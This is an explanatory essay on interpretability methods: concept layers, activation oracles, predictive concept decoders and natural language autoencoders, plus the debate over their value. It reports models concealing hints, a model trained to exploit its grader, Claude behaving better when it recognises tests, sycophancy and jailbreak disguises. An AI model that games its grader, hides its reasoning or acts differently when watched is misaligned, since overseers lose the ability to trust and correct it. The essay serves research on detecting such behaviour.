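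A language model needs far more properties than anyone could list by hand. Madsen and colleagues had another language model tag 44 million passages of text, then grouped the tags by meaning and removed duplicates. This produced a library of 33,732 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. They then trained a smaller model to label the training text with these concepts.

The concept layer sits between the main network and the output layer. It splits the main network's final list of activations h into three parts:

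h = k + u + e

Each labelled concept has its own direction, and k is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the amount the layer assigns to it. Similarly, u is a weighted sum over a much larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself, and e is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each part contributes separately to the score of every possible token.

Suppose the token "olive" has a score of 6, with 3.5 from labelled concepts, 1.5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder. If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 2 of the 3.5, a user can calculate in advance that switching it off will lower the score to 4.

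The three parts always add up exactly, even when the concepts describe the activations badly, because e is defined as the difference. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the prediction comes from labelled concepts and whether the labels are right. Training encourages both by rewarding correct concept predictions and randomly dropping parts of the remainder. A prediction that depends on unlabelled concepts can't be explained in words until someone works out what those concepts mean.

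Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training two kinds of language model, each with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, but this penalty did not grow with scale. Four measures of interpretability improved:

- The models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately.
- They separated labelled and unlabelled concepts more cleanly.
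- They relied more on concepts and less on the remainder.
- The directions for labelled concepts matched their names more closely.

The full Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The first measure partly reflects ordinary capability, because recognising that a passage is about Mediterranean cuisine is a classification task, and larger models tend to do better at such tasks. A correct label can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that carries hidden information about gender.

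They checked the names by showing people lists of words typical of the passages with a given concept. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and found them incoherent in 17 per cent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that many of the names describe the text well, but it doesn't test what the model's directions represent.

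The layer's position limits what the scaling result shows. The main network does nearly all the computation before the layer, and its steps have no concept labels. A similar layer at the end of InceptionV1 could show that "wheels" and "windows" raised the score for a car, but not how the network had detected a wheel. A larger main network could reach the same familiar concepts through increasingly unfamiliar steps, even as the four measures improved. Madsen and colleagues state explicitly that they offer guarantees for particular questions about an output and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

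The results from the sparse models and Steerling-8B are therefore consistent about how much compute readable parts require. Forcing every step to have few connections takes far more compute, while Steerling-8B needs little extra because it leaves almost every step unconstrained.

### Evidence about the most capable models

The best evidence about alien concepts comes from AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. It learned only by playing against itself, so there was no obvious reason to expect human chess concepts in its network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) nevertheless found surprisingly complex ones.

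*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes the later experiment with four grandmasters, for which researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human ones to find concepts that were new to people. The grandmasters' improvement therefore suggests that experts can learn some of the concepts in Olah's fourth stretch. Neither study estimated what share of the network's concepts people could learn, and chess is a narrow domain with clear rules and a long tradition of analysis.

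For language models, the detailed evidence comes from models much less capable than the best ones. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into pieces has 67 million weights, and the readable sparse models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. Feature lists exist for larger models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2 as providing autoencoders and transcoders for a family of open models with up to 27 billion weights.

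Within this range, larger models clearly have more parts, and their most useful features seem to become cleaner. Superposition plausibly explains the falling scores for neurons, so those scores are weak evidence that the underlying features are becoming alien. No study has yet tested Olah's curve directly by following the same kind of computation through increasingly capable models and checking whether each step remains as easy to understand.

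The large number of parts is the more immediate obstacle. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting methods from physics to summarise many small parts as a few larger ones, with limits on the error this introduces. Gao and colleagues expect that explanations of complex behaviour in capable models would be so large that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that such models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, more labour and better summaries would not be enough.

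## Training an AI system to interpret the whole network

If an explanation of a large network would be too long to read, people could train another AI system to learn about the network and answer their questions. This system takes the network's activations as input and replies in ordinary language, so nobody has to find and label every part by hand.

Jacob Steinhardt, of the research organisation Transluce, proposed a general recipe in December 2025:

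1. Choose a task that an assistant can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. Examples are predicting what happens when someone changes certain activations, or finding the neurons to switch off to stop a given behaviour.
2. Train an AI assistant on a very large number of examples of this task.
3. Make what the assistant has learned available to people, either by forcing the information through a readable bottleneck or by rewarding the assistant for clear explanations.

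A computer can check the assistant's work by running the network, so developers can keep adding data and computing power to the training. Steinhardt expects the assistant to become better than any person at understanding one particular model. In this method, he values sparse features because people can inspect a short list of them, not because they undo superposition.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

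In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. The assistant consists of an encoder and a decoder.

The encoder works like a TopK sparse autoencoder. For each token, it reads the activations a of one middle layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned directions, which Huang and colleagues call concepts. It then converts the result back into 4,096 numbers:

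a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's output, a′ doesn't have to match a. It only has to be useful to the decoder.

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights. It receives a′ for each token instead of the original activations, followed by a question, and writes an answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to pick concepts that help with many different questions.

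Huang and colleagues began training with 48-token passages of ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three equal pieces and ran Llama on the first two. The encoder compressed Llama's activations on the middle piece, and the decoder had to predict the last piece from that compressed version. When only the first piece mentions a bakery, the decoder can learn about it only if Llama's activations on the middle piece still carry that information and the encoder preserves it.

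In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use. Adding a training term that pulls unused concepts towards the current activations kept more than 90 per cent of the concepts active.

Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as whether the user was married. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. With enough web text in the first stage, the decoder did about as well as a similar one that took Llama's activations directly as input, so the short list loses little of the information needed for these questions. Using an ordinary sparse autoencoder as the encoder gave poor results.

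The more interesting tests cover things Llama does not report about itself. In one, the researchers asked it for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever calculation, whereas the decoder was much more likely to mention the hint. In another test, they disguised harmful requests so that Llama would comply. When they framed a request as a dream, the decoder named the harmful action half the time, and every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time.

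The list can also leave out information that the decoder needs. For a more complicated disguise, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often when it received the activations directly instead of the list, although it had never been trained that way. Bypassing the list also gave the best results on the secret hints. More training narrowed such gaps, but the concepts' interpretability scores levelled off after about 100 million tokens.

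### Tracing an answer back to the list

People can check which concepts a surprising answer from the decoder came from. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, the most active concepts included one whose description mentions legal contexts.

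They treat this as independent support because a separate automated process wrote the descriptions. But the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts, so some agreement is expected even if legal worries had no effect on the refusals. The description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events.

A second case, in which Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, has better support. When asked what Llama was considering besides numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake. Their intervention shows that dates influence Llama's answer, which the list of active concepts alone could not establish.

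Even a short list of concepts can be hard to interpret. In one example, the system message hinted that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". The decoder can learn that such names go with male users, but a person who read only the labels might think the conversation was about Jeff and Luis. The decoder also receives numbers instead of labels, so it can use information that the labels leave out.

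### Interpreters without a concept list

Activation oracles have no list between the network and the answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to accept activations in place of words. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add an activation v from the network under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

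h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rest of the prompt is a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The roughly one million training examples include questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and tasks that involve predicting the words just before or after the activations.

In one of the main tests, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, the models had learned facts about invented people. When the prompt contained only a person's name, oracles for three open models gave the right favourite food, sport or other detail about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. The prompt did not contain these facts, so the oracles must have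 extracted some information from the activations.

Natural language autoencoders also have no fixed list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English replaces a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary.

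The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction ĥ comes to the original activation h. The overall score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. A question-answering oracle would have helped only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

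In another test, AI agents investigated a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used natural language autoencoders to compare models before and after extra training. They recovered most of the secret words but were worse than the best comparison methods at detecting misalignment.

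### Where the answers have been wrong

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on more realistic tasks. Nearly half the answers were too vague to be useful, such as "the model is uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but wrong. While a model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering the number of eggs laid by two hens. When asked which number a model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the true answers were −8,369 and 909.

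Even when an oracle's answer is correct, it may not come from the model's reasoning. Oracles learn to reconstruct nearby text from activations, so an oracle may just repeat a word from the prompt. To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a missing fact, then collected activations on identical words from both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. On politically sensitive topics that a Chinese model lies about, an oracle built from the same family of models did at least as well without activations as with them.

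Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replied that part of the problem was measurement. Some oracles answer "No" to almost everything but still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On one test for sycophancy (shifting answers towards the user's opinion), an oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but it ranked a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83 per cent of the time. Measurement does not explain all the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same ranking measure on their own sycophancy test and got at most 60 per cent.

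Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles. They wrote questions about what a model would do next that were hard to answer from the preceding text alone, and gave the oracles activations from five layers. The score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The new oracles were less vague but still often made things up.

One simple check is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and accepted only those on which at least eight agreed, 94 per cent were right, but only 19 per cent of cases met that threshold. Repeating the question also doesn't expose an error that an oracle makes consistently, such as answering 10 to every sum.

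*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that reconstruction is a limited check on a natural language autoencoder's descriptions, because it shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, not that its claims are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* demonstrates this with an autoencoder that researchers started on implausible statements. It learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one, while 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible.

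The two halves of an autoencoder can therefore share a code that misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This rules out a code that depends on exact wording, but not one that survives translation. For example, if "whales" always stood for tax law, the French word "baleines" would work just as well.

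The researchers' own autoencoders started from sensible summaries written by Claude. The descriptions are usually right about the general theme but less reliable about details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims. The researchers put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at several tokens.

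Statements about the input are easy to check against the text, but nobody can look up what a model internally represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised that it was being tested. They made some tests more realistic and adjusted Claude's activations to strengthen or weaken this recognition. The measurements generally moved in the expected direction, even when Claude wrote nothing about being tested. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, although the percentages have no absolute meaning.

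A report of nothing dangerous is harder to interpret, because the interpreter may be unable to name a dangerous concept that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a particular concept, usually while giving confident answers, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it.

### How much understanding people need

Researchers disagree about whether studying a network's parts is worth the effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that it probably is not. They think a large AI model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If a billionfold compression were possible, they suggest, nobody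 would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to problems in earlier interpretability work. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried different text. In the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, researchers took months to find parts involved in a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

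The compression argument is strong against one-paragraph explanations but weaker against an explanation as long as a large program, which people read a piece at a time. Both kinds of explanation may fail in rare cases. For example, the six-piece explanation of "The princess lost" failed once other pieces of the network were switched on.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. They have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. They reject neurons and circuits as the units of explanation, but honesty is an intermediate concept, and a pattern across neurons can be a component.

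Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. The microprocessor experiment is a reason for caution, because that system was also closed, deterministic and fully recorded. Potts is more convincing in answering the charge that the work has no practical value, citing, for example, researchers who in 2013 used a new method of analysis to improve an image classifier to a record level. Potts concedes that safety is the hardest case. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed its behaviour and fixed its training. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of its internals helped.

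Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' reconstruction scores and felt it had learned little. It learned more from practical tests. For example, its prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would generalise better to unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false.

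Its main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, partly because it recognised the tests. Researchers compared a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the activations, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood the model only very partially, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

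Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse models with readable circuits, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

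As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs, while a sparse model's circuit for a similarly complex task needs about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But the sparse models are small and were trained to be readable. Gao also accepts that fully understanding a network might be impossible.

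One commenter argued that understanding a whole network is impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about the network without delegating to another system. To be certain of even one answer, the person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change that answer.

### Whether people can do without intermediate concepts

Steinhardt proposes delegating interpretation to an AI assistant, an approach the commenter excludes. The assistant would eventually understand the whole network, and people would ask it whatever they need to know.

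Training an AI system to interpret the whole network does not remove the need for intermediate concepts. In Predictive Concept Decoders, every answer passes through an explicit list of concepts. Interpreters without such a list still need intermediate concepts in their answers, such as "the model is planning to rhyme with 'rabbit'" or "the model takes the user for a Russian speaker". If an interpreter predicted only the output, people would learn what the network will do but not why. For example, an exact copy of a network predicts its behaviour perfectly but does not help anyone understand it.

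People can ask questions about a network without first compiling a complete catalogue of concepts, but they have to trust an interpreter about as large and opaque as the network. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle is a black box that does not reveal how it reached an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbalizer might infer things that the activation does not contain, and that its descriptions give no insight into the algorithms a network uses. If a second interpreter checked the first, people would still need a reason to trust the second.

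The most convincing checks test the network itself. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. About half the time, the new line rhymed as intended, often ending in "mouse" or "house". This evidence comes from Claude's own output, so it doesn't depend on trusting the verbalizer. Finding the faulty training data behind the Russian replies provided similar independent confirmation.

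Such checks test one claim at a time and can't rule out that an interpreter has left out something important. They also reveal little about how a network combines its concepts. Steinhardt suggests replacing the flat list with something more structured, such as logical formulas, and training assistants to make claims that people can test. An assistant that could state which concepts a network combines, and by what rule, would give people a component-level explanation.
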